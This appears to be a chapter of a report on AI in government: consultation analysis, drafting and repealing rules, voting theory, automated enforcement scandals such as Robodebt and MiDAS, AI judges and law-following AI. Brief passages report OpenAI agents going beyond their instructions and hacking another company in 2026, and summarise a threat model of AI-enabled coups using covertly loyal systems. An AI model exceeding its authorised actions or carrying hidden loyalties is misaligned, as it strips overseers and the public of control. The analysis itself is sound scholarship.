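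Part of the UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares the tool's work with that of analysts who never saw its output, so it could not influence them. The tool found about 75 per cent of the themes that the analysts had found, and scored 0.75 for assigning themes to replies. When reviewers could see its output, the figures were 90 per cent and 0.93. The two tests used different questions, so the gap is not an exact measure of the tool's influence on reviewers. It does suggest that the lower figures are the safer guide, and they are still respectable, since experts also disagree about what a reply means.

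It is harder to judge how well Consult handles rare points, because when the Incubator for AI checked whether the tool's mistakes changed the order of the themes, it left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of replies. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the most common views, but a consultation can also reveal problems that few people mention. One benefits adviser who notices that blind claimants cannot complete the new form may be more useful than a thousand replies that simply agree. The transport department's tool lists rare themes separately, which is meant to catch such replies.

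Even if every reply is sorted correctly, somebody has to decide what counts as one theme. If 1,000 people reply to a consultation on a congestion charge, 300 might say it is too high, 220 might want an exemption for home carers, and another 200 might want one for hospital night staff. If these count as three themes, price ranks first and ministers will probably discuss it. If an official merges the two exemptions into "health and care workers", that theme ranks first with 420. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues for this reason that people should be able to trace a summary back to the original replies and contest it. Under Consult, the officials who approve the themes may be the same ones who want the charge.

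The best-known use of Consult so far concerned Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. An independent commission on water received more than 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government said this had sped up its decision to abolish Ofwat (MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025)), but did not say that the tool had changed the decision.

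Consult has spread slowly since then. In September 2026 it was handling only a few live consultations, with a wider rollout planned for 2027, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Local councils have tried a similar tool, PlanAI, on planning consultations. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that PlanAI helped with large volumes of replies but was "not a replacement for officer expertise".

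### Finding and comparing options

Once officials know what people want, they need some idea of what has worked elsewhere. The British charity Nesta has built an AI tool, Policy Atlas, that searches and summarises policy research from around the world. Forty people at the health department have tried it on live questions (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026, *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*). It could help an official with two days to brief a minister find relevant studies they would otherwise miss.

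The way an AI reads documents affects the evidence it draws from them. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) had AI read 63 United Nations documents in four ways and found no technical criterion for choosing among these methods. They concluded that people have to choose, weighing speed and cost against depth and oversight.

Comparing policy options also requires choosing what to measure. Suppose a government can afford one of two flood barriers. One protects 1,000 homes worth £400,000 each, and the other protects 1,500 homes worth £150,000 each. The first protects more property by value, £400 million against £225 million, but the second protects 500 more households. Even if an AI system could forecast the floods perfectly, it could not determine which measure the government ought to use.

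If officials ask an AI system for its three best flood barrier designs and tell it to maximise the value of the property protected, all three may protect the expensive homes and differ only in whether they use concrete or steel. The minister would then be choosing only the material, and the poorer district would already have been excluded without a vote.

### Drafting and repealing rules

The US Department of Transportation has gone further than most in planning to draft regulations with AI. In December 2025 more than a hundred of its staff watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini. Attendees told the news organisation ProPublica that the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft within thirty days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. Staff would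 correct the draft, and the White House office that reviews regulations would still see it. By January 2026 the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

One employee recalled that in the demonstration Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the actual regulatory text. Models have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence of what they can draft now. The presenter's view that most of a rule's preamble is "word salad" is a more lasting worry. In the preamble, an agency explains, for example, why it chose one braking distance over a shorter one and how it answered the objections. American courts can strike down a rule if the agency has not reasoned its way to it. If officials pick the distance and AI then makes up the reasons, the preamble no longer records how they decided, and if AI also picks the distance,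 the officials have only agreed to its choice.

They may also lack the expertise to disagree. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than a hundred lawyers. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense to try such tools, but "with a lot of skepticism".

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led at first, used AI to repeal federal regulations. In July 2025, it planned to have a tool examine about 200,000 of them and to eliminate half, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The tool marked rules for elimination on the grounds that federal law no longer required them (Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*). A safety rule can be lawful and useful even if no statute requires it,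 so by choosing this test, DOGE had decided against such rules before the tool read any of them.

At the housing department, the tool went through 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks and recommended keeping, deleting or partly deleting each one. Lawyers would then review the results, and staff would make the final decision. But the instructions, which campaigners obtained under freedom of information law, called elimination "the default case" (FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*). Employees had to enter reasons in a spreadsheet to save a rule, but not to accept its removal. In practice, this comes close to letting AI decide unless a person vetoes.

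It is unclear whether the tool ever removed a housing rule. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the official register of regulations showed whether it had, and the department's list of its AI systems omits the tool. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants AI to monitor laws after they come into force as well. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which will use AI to link federal and local laws with court rulings, track their effects and recommend changes. The government expects to make laws up to 70 per cent faster (Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*). The Cabinet's secretariat described the scheme in more detail in a January 2026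 white paper written with the AI company Presight and the accountancy firm PwC (Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* (2026)).

Under that plan, people set the parameters, AI drafts within them, and policymakers decide whether to adjust a law when the data suggest it is not working, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The AI's recommendations then depend heavily on how success is measured. If a labour law's measures include business registrations but not injuries at work, the system will keep recommending changes that suit employers, each supported by data. The UAE's Federal National Council is only half elected and mainly advises, so it is a weaker check on such changes than an elected parliament might be elsewhere. The federal authority for AI and data that the government created in June 2026 reports to the Cabinet (Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes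 Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026)), so oversight of AI also remains inside the executive.

### Weighing conflicting interests

So far AI has mostly prepared material for people to debate. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether it could also help with the debate itself. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and ran experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

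In a typical session, about five people each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model wrote several statements that the whole group might accept. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the most promising. The members then rated and ranked statements and wrote criticisms of the leading one. They received revised versions that took the criticisms into account and made the final choice themselves.

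In one experiment, with 439 participants in 75 groups, one member of each group acted as mediator and, like the AI, wrote statements, with a financial reward for writing ones the others liked. The other members preferred the AI's statements 56 per cent of the time and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. The AI's advantage was modest, and the human mediators had no training in mediation.

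After the process, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. In an evenly split group of a hundred, that would mean about four people changing sides. The machine's revised statements gave extra weight to the critics instead of simply repeating the majority's view. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people recruited to be representative of the UK population.

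But the statements had no practical consequences. No participant stood to lose a benefit or pay a tax because of one, so nobody had a strong reason to misrepresent an opinion to steer the result. The participants wrote to the machine and never argued with one another face to face. The machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The results also do not show whether people whose views had moved closer together would still hold those views a year later, after a newspaper campaign.

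In a 2018 talk, *A Bold Idea to Replace Politicians*, the physicist César Hidalgo argued that people elect representatives partly because nobody has time to read every bill. He proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would learn their views from data they chose to share and predict how they would vote. The citizen could approve each vote or let the agent vote on its own, and could switch to another agent if it did badly.

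The proposal is attractive because someone who likes a party's health policy and hates its transport policy currently has to take both. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea on policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models predicted people's choices better than a rule that assumed everyone backs all of their preferred candidate's proposals. In the first version of the paper, the models predicted individuals' choices correctly 69 to 76 per cent of the time, and were more accurate for liberal and college-educated people.

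An agent with that record would cast roughly three wrong votes in ten, and the errors would be unevenly distributed. Today's models would probably do better. The larger difference from the Habermas Machine is that Hidalgo's agents could turn a prediction straight into a vote. DeepMind's Habermas Machine used its predictions to pick statements for people to read, and some of those people then changed their minds. With Hidalgo's agents, a citizen who might have changed sides after hearing a neighbour's story would have a vote cast for their old view, and might not find out that there had been a vote.

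Suppose the agents still become perfect and know exactly what everyone wants. Three councillors, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have enough money for only one of three projects. The table shows how much benefit each councillor sees in each project, out of ten.

| | Cheaper buses | School roof | Tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Chloe | 6 | 2 | 8 |

On a three-member council, Ana and Chloe prefer the buses to the roof, Ana and Ben prefer the roof to the tax cut, and Ben and Chloe prefer the tax cut to the buses. Whatever the council picks, two members would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They can arise even when every member is well informed and has consistent preferences.

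The person who runs the meeting can now get any result by choosing the order of the votes. If the council first chooses between the buses and the roof, the buses win but then lose to the tax cut. If it starts with the roof and the tax cut, the roof wins but then loses to the buses. If it starts with the tax cut and the buses, the tax cut wins but then loses to the roof. The chair can also change the result by leaving an option off the list. Without the roof, the tax cut wins, and without the tax cut, the buses win. An AI system that drew up the shortlist would have the same power to change the result, intentionally or not.

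In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet all of the following conditions when there are three or more options. The rule should turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person should always get their way. The theorem covers every possible rule, so a superintelligence could not find an exception. It would have to give up one of the conditions, and people can reasonably disagree about which.

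The Habermas Machine's designers made such a choice when they adopted the Schulze method, a voting rule under which adding an option can change the order of the others. In the councillors' case, the method gives a three-way tie. Drawing lots would treat all three options alike and requires no intelligence, but somebody would have to decide to do it.

AI could avoid Arrow's theorem by using how strongly people feel as well as the order of their preferences. Adding up the benefits in the table puts the buses first with 16, ahead of the roof with 14 and the tax cut with 13. But the buses leave Ben with nothing, so a council that wanted the worst-off member to do as well as possible would choose the roof, where the lowest score is 2. Both methods assume that one of Ana's points is worth the same as one of Ben's, which no measurement can establish until someone decides how to compare people.

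AI may be most useful here if it can find a fourth option. For example, the school could share a bus contract and the savings could pay for part of the roof. The Habermas Machine does something similar with written statements, and many political disputes probably have a compromise that nobody has thought of yet. But where the money can cover only one project, some people will lose out, and the council has to be able to explain why.

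### Who may adopt a law

Legislators sometimes adopt AI's work without knowing it. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, later told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had written it and that he had not changed a word. The law was valid because the council had voted for it.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, until then a chatbot for public services, would become a minister and assess bids for government contracts, to make public tenders "100% free of corruption". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, so the appointment looked symbolic from the start, as Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) explains. A decree of 19 September made Rama responsible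 for the virtual ministry, according to Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*.

As of August 2026, Diella had not taken over the tenders. The government still said it would "eventually" help to evaluate them, but had not fully explained how (IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026)). Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence of Diella making decisions autonomously. Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. The alleged scheme does not include Diella's development, and the investigation continues. Rama still defended Diella in September 2026, telling the UN General Assembly that it makes public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)).

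The investigation shows a weakness in the original idea. Even if the program itself isn't rigged, dishonest people can corrupt its contract awards by choosing its criteria or editing the bids it receives. Using a program also removes the risk of prison that a minister would face for signing a corrupt contract.

American lawyers have debated whether Congress could give rule-making power to a machine. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but courts let Congress pass some of it to agencies if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. In *Regulating by Robot*, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2017) argue that machine learning can meet this test, because courts have accepted principles as vague as "the public interest" and a learning algorithm needs a much more precise, mathematical goal. Courts are also wary of giving power to private parties, who might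 use it for themselves, but Coglianese and Lehr say that an algorithm has no interests of its own and is more like a measuring instrument. They assume that officials would still set its goal.

Their argument fits the systems of 2017 better than those of 2026. A model such as Gemini drafts from instructions in ordinary English, which can be as vague as any statute, and OpenAI's agents have gone well beyond their instructions this year. The company behind a model also has its own interests. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns the driverless-car company Waymo, whose vehicles the Department of Transportation regulates. Nobody has shown that this affected any draft, but a court worried about private power might well ask whether it did.

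Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron (2021) object on different grounds in *The Automated Administrative State*. Congress gives agencies power because they have expertise and can use judgement in cases that lawmakers did not foresee. Calo and Citron argue that an agency undermines that reason if it replaces its experts with software it cannot explain. A transport department that loses a hundred lawyers and has the rest proofread the software's output would be an example. Coglianese and Lehr could answer that a system adds to the department's expertise if it predicts crashes better than its engineers can. That seems right as long as some engineers remain who can tell when the system is wrong.

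In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court kept the "intelligible principle" test and allowed a private company to calculate the charges that fund a telephone and internet subsidy, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) kept the final decision. On that reasoning, judges might let an agency use AI to recommend a rule but not to adopt one. The distinction may be small in practice, because under the FCC's regulations the company's figures take effect if the commission does nothing for fourteen days. An agency might try to defend AI-written rules that become binding in the same way, but that would be harder because setting safety standards involves far more judgement than calculating a charge.

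Other constitutions set different limits on delegating law-making power. Article 80 of Germany's Basic Law allows a statute to give rule-making power only to the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments, and the statute must specify the content, purpose and scope of that power. Giving it to an AI would therefore need a constitutional amendment. The British Parliament faces no such written limit and could probably give an AI this power through an ordinary Act. A later Parliament could repeal the Act, provided that it still had people who knew how to write the rules.

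## AI in law enforcement and the courts

Most people never read the laws that bind them. They encounter a law when an inspector, a benefits clerk or a judge applies it to them, and any of these officials may apply it leniently or let the matter drop. Handing enforcement to AI would affect three jobs: detecting a possible breach, deciding whether the person is guilty or liable, and imposing the consequence, such as a fine, a frozen bank account or an arrest. A speed camera only detects possible breaches, while the AI system in the imagined city with the congestion charge did all three jobs.

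### What discretion is for

People who enforce and apply the law make exceptions that no legislature could fully list in advance. A police officer who sees someone cross an empty road against a red light at three in the morning will usually do nothing, because the rule exists to prevent accidents and there was no risk of one. A prosecutor can drop the case against a teenager who stole a sandwich, and a judge can give a first offender a lighter sentence. A bailiff who comes to evict a family and finds a sick child can come back next week.

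Discretion also helps expose bad laws. In eighteenth-century England a thief who took goods worth 40 shillings from a house could hang, so juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings, a practice the jurist William Blackstone called "pious perjury". In 1830 bankers themselves asked Parliament to stop hanging forgers, because juries that expected a hanging would not convict. Similarly, the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued in *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013) that laws against gay sex and cannabis changed partly because many people had broken them without getting caught. If the police had caught everyone, few voters would have known anyone who broke those laws and lived happily.

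Near-perfect enforcement would also make existing penalties harsher in effect. Suppose a driver goes slightly over the speed limit once a day, the police catch one such offence in 500, and the fine is £100. The driver pays about £73 a year on average. If AI caught every offence, the same driver would owe £36,500 a year under the same law. To keep the old level of deterrence, the legislature would have to lower penalties before AI enforcement began, in this case by cutting the fine to 20p. Lower penalties might well be an improvement, since courts impose some harsh sentences mainly to deter the many offenders who are not caught.

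### Slow, biased and corrupt officials

Police officers can choose to ignore one pedestrian and stop another because of his skin colour. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Racial Disparities in Police Stops Across the United States*, examined nearly 100 million traffic stops. Black drivers made up a smaller share of the drivers stopped after dark, when officers find it harder to see a driver's race, than of those stopped in daylight. This suggests bias in the daytime stops.

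Irrelevant numbers can also influence sentencing. In an experiment that Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack published in 2006, German legal professionals rolled a pair of loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave sentences of about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one. Training does not seem to help much, at least with prejudice. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites evidence that reductions in implicit bias last only hours or days.

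Officials can also take bribes, which a speed camera can't, and they are slow. India's courts had more than 50 million cases pending in 2025. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 fraud investigations open in December 2022 and had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them. An honest claimant may lose their home while waiting a year for a careful official to clear them.

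Supporters of automated enforcement can therefore argue that mercy that depends on the official's mood is worth little. A city could write "ignore pedestrians on empty roads" into the software, and everyone would get the same leniency. This works for exceptions that somebody has thought of. For others, either a person has to notice that the case is unusual or the AI system has to make the exception itself. The automated schemes that governments have tried so far did neither.

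### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began using software to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total. The software divided that total evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The year's income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The student had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the software counted A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of those fortnights and calculated a debt. The student then had to find old payslips to disprove it. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the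 debts went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year.

The Robodebt scheme ran for four and a half years and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them (The New Daily (2023)). Tribunals repeatedly struck down income averaging, but the scheme continued (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). Each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The Federal Court ruled the method unlawful in November 2019. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

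The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that officials had ignored serious doubts about the scheme's legality. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's report, which called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

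### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The harshest part of the Dutch system was a rule made by people. The state paid part of working parents' childcare costs, and parents paid the rest. The tax office took back the whole allowance from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share.

For example, a family might have childcare costs of €15,000 and receive 80 per cent of that, or €12,000. If the parents could prove only €2,700 of their €3,000 share, they owed the full €12,000 under the all-or-nothing rule, instead of the €240 they would have owed under a proportional rule.

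From 2013 the tax office used software that scored applications for risk to help choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the program used nationality as one factor and gave officials no reason for a high score. According to NL Times (2020), officials also treated dual nationality as suspicious, mistook form-filling errors for fraud and stopped allowances without giving reasons.

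Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes (Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024)). The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the tax office's all-or-nothing approach to reclaiming benefits for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

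A second inquiry in 2024 blamed nearly everyone with power over the system. It found that most of parliament had failed as both law-maker and supervisor, and that the Council of State had known of the rule's "disastrous consequences" (NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024)). Compensation has gone wrong as well. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, despite warnings from officials (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)).

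### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a US$47 million system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two did not match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they found work. If a claimant did not reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud, and the penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. It also searched six years of old claims, so the accusations reached back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

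By August 2015 MiDAS had produced fraud findings in 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. A full review later reversed 85 per cent of the findings, and the agency began refunding $20.8 million (Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017)). The better-known 93 per cent error rate comes from an earlier review of findings that no person had checked.

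The state auditor found in 2016 that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). Some of them sued in 2015. In January 2024, a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

### Which causes better AI would remove

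These were simple systems. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, and MiDAS followed a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions. The Dutch program was a more complicated statistical model, but it only picked out applications for people to investigate. None of them could understand a letter from a claimant.

A 2026 AI system would detect that a yearly total doesn't show when someone earned the money. It could request the missing payslips from employers, telephone every claimant who had not replied, and take their answers into account. This would probably have prevented most of the false accusations in Australia and Michigan, because they arose from missing evidence that somebody could have obtained.

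A better system would not have helped the Dutch family with the €300 gap, because the gap was real and the rule made them repay everything. It would have found more such families, and sooner.

Government lawyers warned in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging was unlawful, and the tribunals kept repeating it. Better AI might have given the Australian government the same warning, but officials had no reason to listen, because Robodebt was a budget measure and the money it promised was already in the government's plans. Michigan's agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). A government that needs money can tell any system, however intelligent, to demand repayment on weak evidence.

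Better AI would not by itself make mistakes faster to correct. Robodebt sent its notices over a period of years, and it also took years for the courts to stop it. A modern system could send the same number of notices in a day, but a court case would still take at least months.

### False accusations at scale

Even a fair rule and an accurate system can produce many false accusations when most people are honest. Suppose a government receives 10 million benefit claims, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent. Its AI system detects 95 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones. The system would then flag 95,000 fraudulent claims and 198,000 honest ones.

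| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Honest claims | 198,000 | 9,702,000 | 9,900,000 |

The system makes 95,000 correct accusations and 198,000 false ones, so about two in three of the people it accuses are innocent. A minister could still truthfully announce that it classifies 98 per cent of claims correctly. For 95 per cent of its accusations to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,000 honest claims.

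If the system deters most cheats, a larger share of the people it accuses will be honest. If fraud falls to 0.1 per cent of claims, the system will catch 9,500 fraudsters and accuse 199,800 honest people.

However, officials could check each flagged claim before anyone is accused. At half an hour for each of the 293,000 flagged claims, this would take about 146,500 hours, or a year's work for roughly a hundred officials, which is a small staff for a system of this size. If those officials wrongly confirmed one honest case in twenty, 9,900 false accusations would remain. Keeping errors that low depends on the officials looking at new evidence. If they read only the misleading record that the AI read, they will tend to make the same mistake, as would a second copy of the model.

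### AI judges in experiments

Recent models compare best with people at the second of the three jobs, deciding who is guilty or liable. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had already put to 31 US federal judges. In some versions the defendant, a general, regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in others he mocked the tribunal. This should have made no difference to the legal question. But when the precedent supported conviction, judges upheld the conviction of every unsympathetic defendant and only 40 per cent of the sympathetic ones. GPT-4o upheld nearly all the convictions in both versions, much as law students did. Each group contained only a handful of judges, so their exact percentages mean little.

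The next experiment used a more ordinary case and more judges. A passenger was badly injured in a car crash, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law would cap this amount at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. In half the versions, the judge had to apply the law of the state where the crash happened. In the others, a looser standard pointed to the law of the state where both people lived.

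Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that 61 federal judges chose the legally correct state 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. Sympathy for either party did not significantly affect the judges this time. They seem to have disliked the limit itself, since 31 per cent of them applied it when the law required 46 per cent to do so.

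Legal scholars disagree about which of these is the better judge. The passenger would lose half a million dollars if her judge followed the Kansas limit, and she could fairly complain that the result depended on which judge she got. But the judges who avoided the limit may have been trying to reach a just result, and the looser standard arguably let some of them do so. Posner and Saran warn that strict rule-following by AI could endanger the rule of law if such departures help the law develop and keep public support.

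The Dutch scandal provides evidence for both sides. An AI judge that followed the law as strictly as GPT-5 did would have upheld the all-or-nothing rule in every case. The human judges on the Council of State could have softened the rule, but they also upheld it for years.

Models have biases of their own. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* found that they were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which a person's good reputation in one respect improves judgements about everything else. But they showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because another person has wronged them. All these tests also used written material, whereas a judge in a real trial may have to decide which of two witnesses is lying.

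### AI in courts and arbitration in 2026

Actual courts have been much more cautious than these results might suggest. The judiciary of England and Wales said in October 2026 that it would adopt AI to "support but not replace judicial decision-making" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*).

Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone (American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025)). Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past awards, according to Mondaq. The AI summarises each side's case, the parties correct the summary, and the AI drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then revises the draft and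 issues the award, so the AI only recommends on the scale of delegation.

Both parties must agree to use the AI arbitrator, and few seem eager to. It had produced no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association expects to extend it to consumer and employment cases (Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*). Consent would mean less in those cases, because many people accept arbitration clauses without reading them when they take a job or open an account.

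Nobody has settled how much a human decision-maker may rely on AI. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI (Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*). In the United States, a court ruled that judicial immunity protected a judge who had allegedly relied "wholly" on AI in an order (Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order*, 2026). A litigant in that position can still appeal against the order but cannot sue the judge, one of several gaps in accountability for automated decisions.

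China has built AI into its ordinary courts on a far larger scale, under a programme called "smart courts". The Hangzhou Internet Court has heard online disputes since 2017, and software in other courts searches for similar cases, checks evidence and warns when a proposed sentence differs from the usual one. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen introduced a language model that helps judges draft rulings. The Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI must never decide cases in place of a judge and that its output is for reference only.

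In practice, judges may find the advice hard to ignore. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2022 that judges had to consult the system in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. Like the American officials who had to fill in a spreadsheet to save a housing rule, judges under this system have extra work only when they disagree. Their superiors can also see from the record who disagrees most often. This could curb corrupt judges, but it could equally discourage brave ones from rejecting a recommendation.

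### Enforcers who can refuse

A ruler who wants to break the law has always needed other people's help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need. Soldiers, police officers and clerks can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly, and a leader who expects this may never give the order. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group could seize or keep power without persuading anyone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about systems that leaders have openly made loyal to themselves and systems with loyalties that a developer or official has hidden in them.

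People have sometimes checked abuses of power by refusing to cooperate. During the Philippine election of 1986, about 35 computer operators walked out of the official count because the displayed totals did not match their own figures. Two weeks later, soldiers refused to fire on the crowds, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the troops held back, and the members voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

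People's refusal to carry out orders often fails as a check, too. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and the troops went in. Officials in Australia and the Netherlands carried out unlawful or ruinous schemes for years, although some of them objected. Still, a ruler has to worry that any general might refuse, and replacing generals takes time.

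Unlike human officers, many AI enforcers may be copies of one model, so they would tend to obey or refuse an order together. If each of a thousand human officers has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, about fifty will refuse and the ruler will face a public mutiny. If the thousand officers are instead copies of a model that has a 5 per cent chance of having been trained to refuse, most likely all of them will obey.

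AI could also do much of what a state does to people without using soldiers. Officials already collect debts from wages, freeze bank accounts and cancel licences by changing a record. An AI system with access to the right databases could cut off the income of everyone in a crowd, even though robots that could arrest them may be some way off.

### Law-following AI

But if developers could reliably train a model to refuse unlawful orders, every copy of it would refuse, whereas no army has ever had all its soldiers refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue for AI agents that refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. They warn of "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever employs them. The duty to refuse would matter most for agents that work for governments.

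Their proposal is modelled on the ordinary law of agency. An employee who commits fraud on the boss's orders is still guilty of fraud, so a boss cannot get around the law just by hiring someone. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their argument that agency law has always assumed that agents have their own duty to obey the law. If AI agents have no such duty, an employer can use them for illegal work that a human employee might refuse for fear of prison.

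An AI system that followed benefits law could have done a lot of good in Australia. It would have refused to send debts based on averaged income in 2015, four years before the Federal Court ruled against them. It would not have helped in the Netherlands, where the highest administrative court approved the rule used to reclaim childcare benefits. Such a system also would not protect people from a government that changed the law first.

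Human law is also hard to apply to AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that much of the law depends on ideas such as intent, which do not carry over easily to machines. Some actions are harmless when one person does them but damaging when millions of AI agents do. For example, police may lawfully watch a person in the street, so an AI system that follows the law might conclude that it could watch everyone. Training is also not yet dependable enough to ensure that AI follows the law, as OpenAI agents showed in 2026 when they hacked another company.

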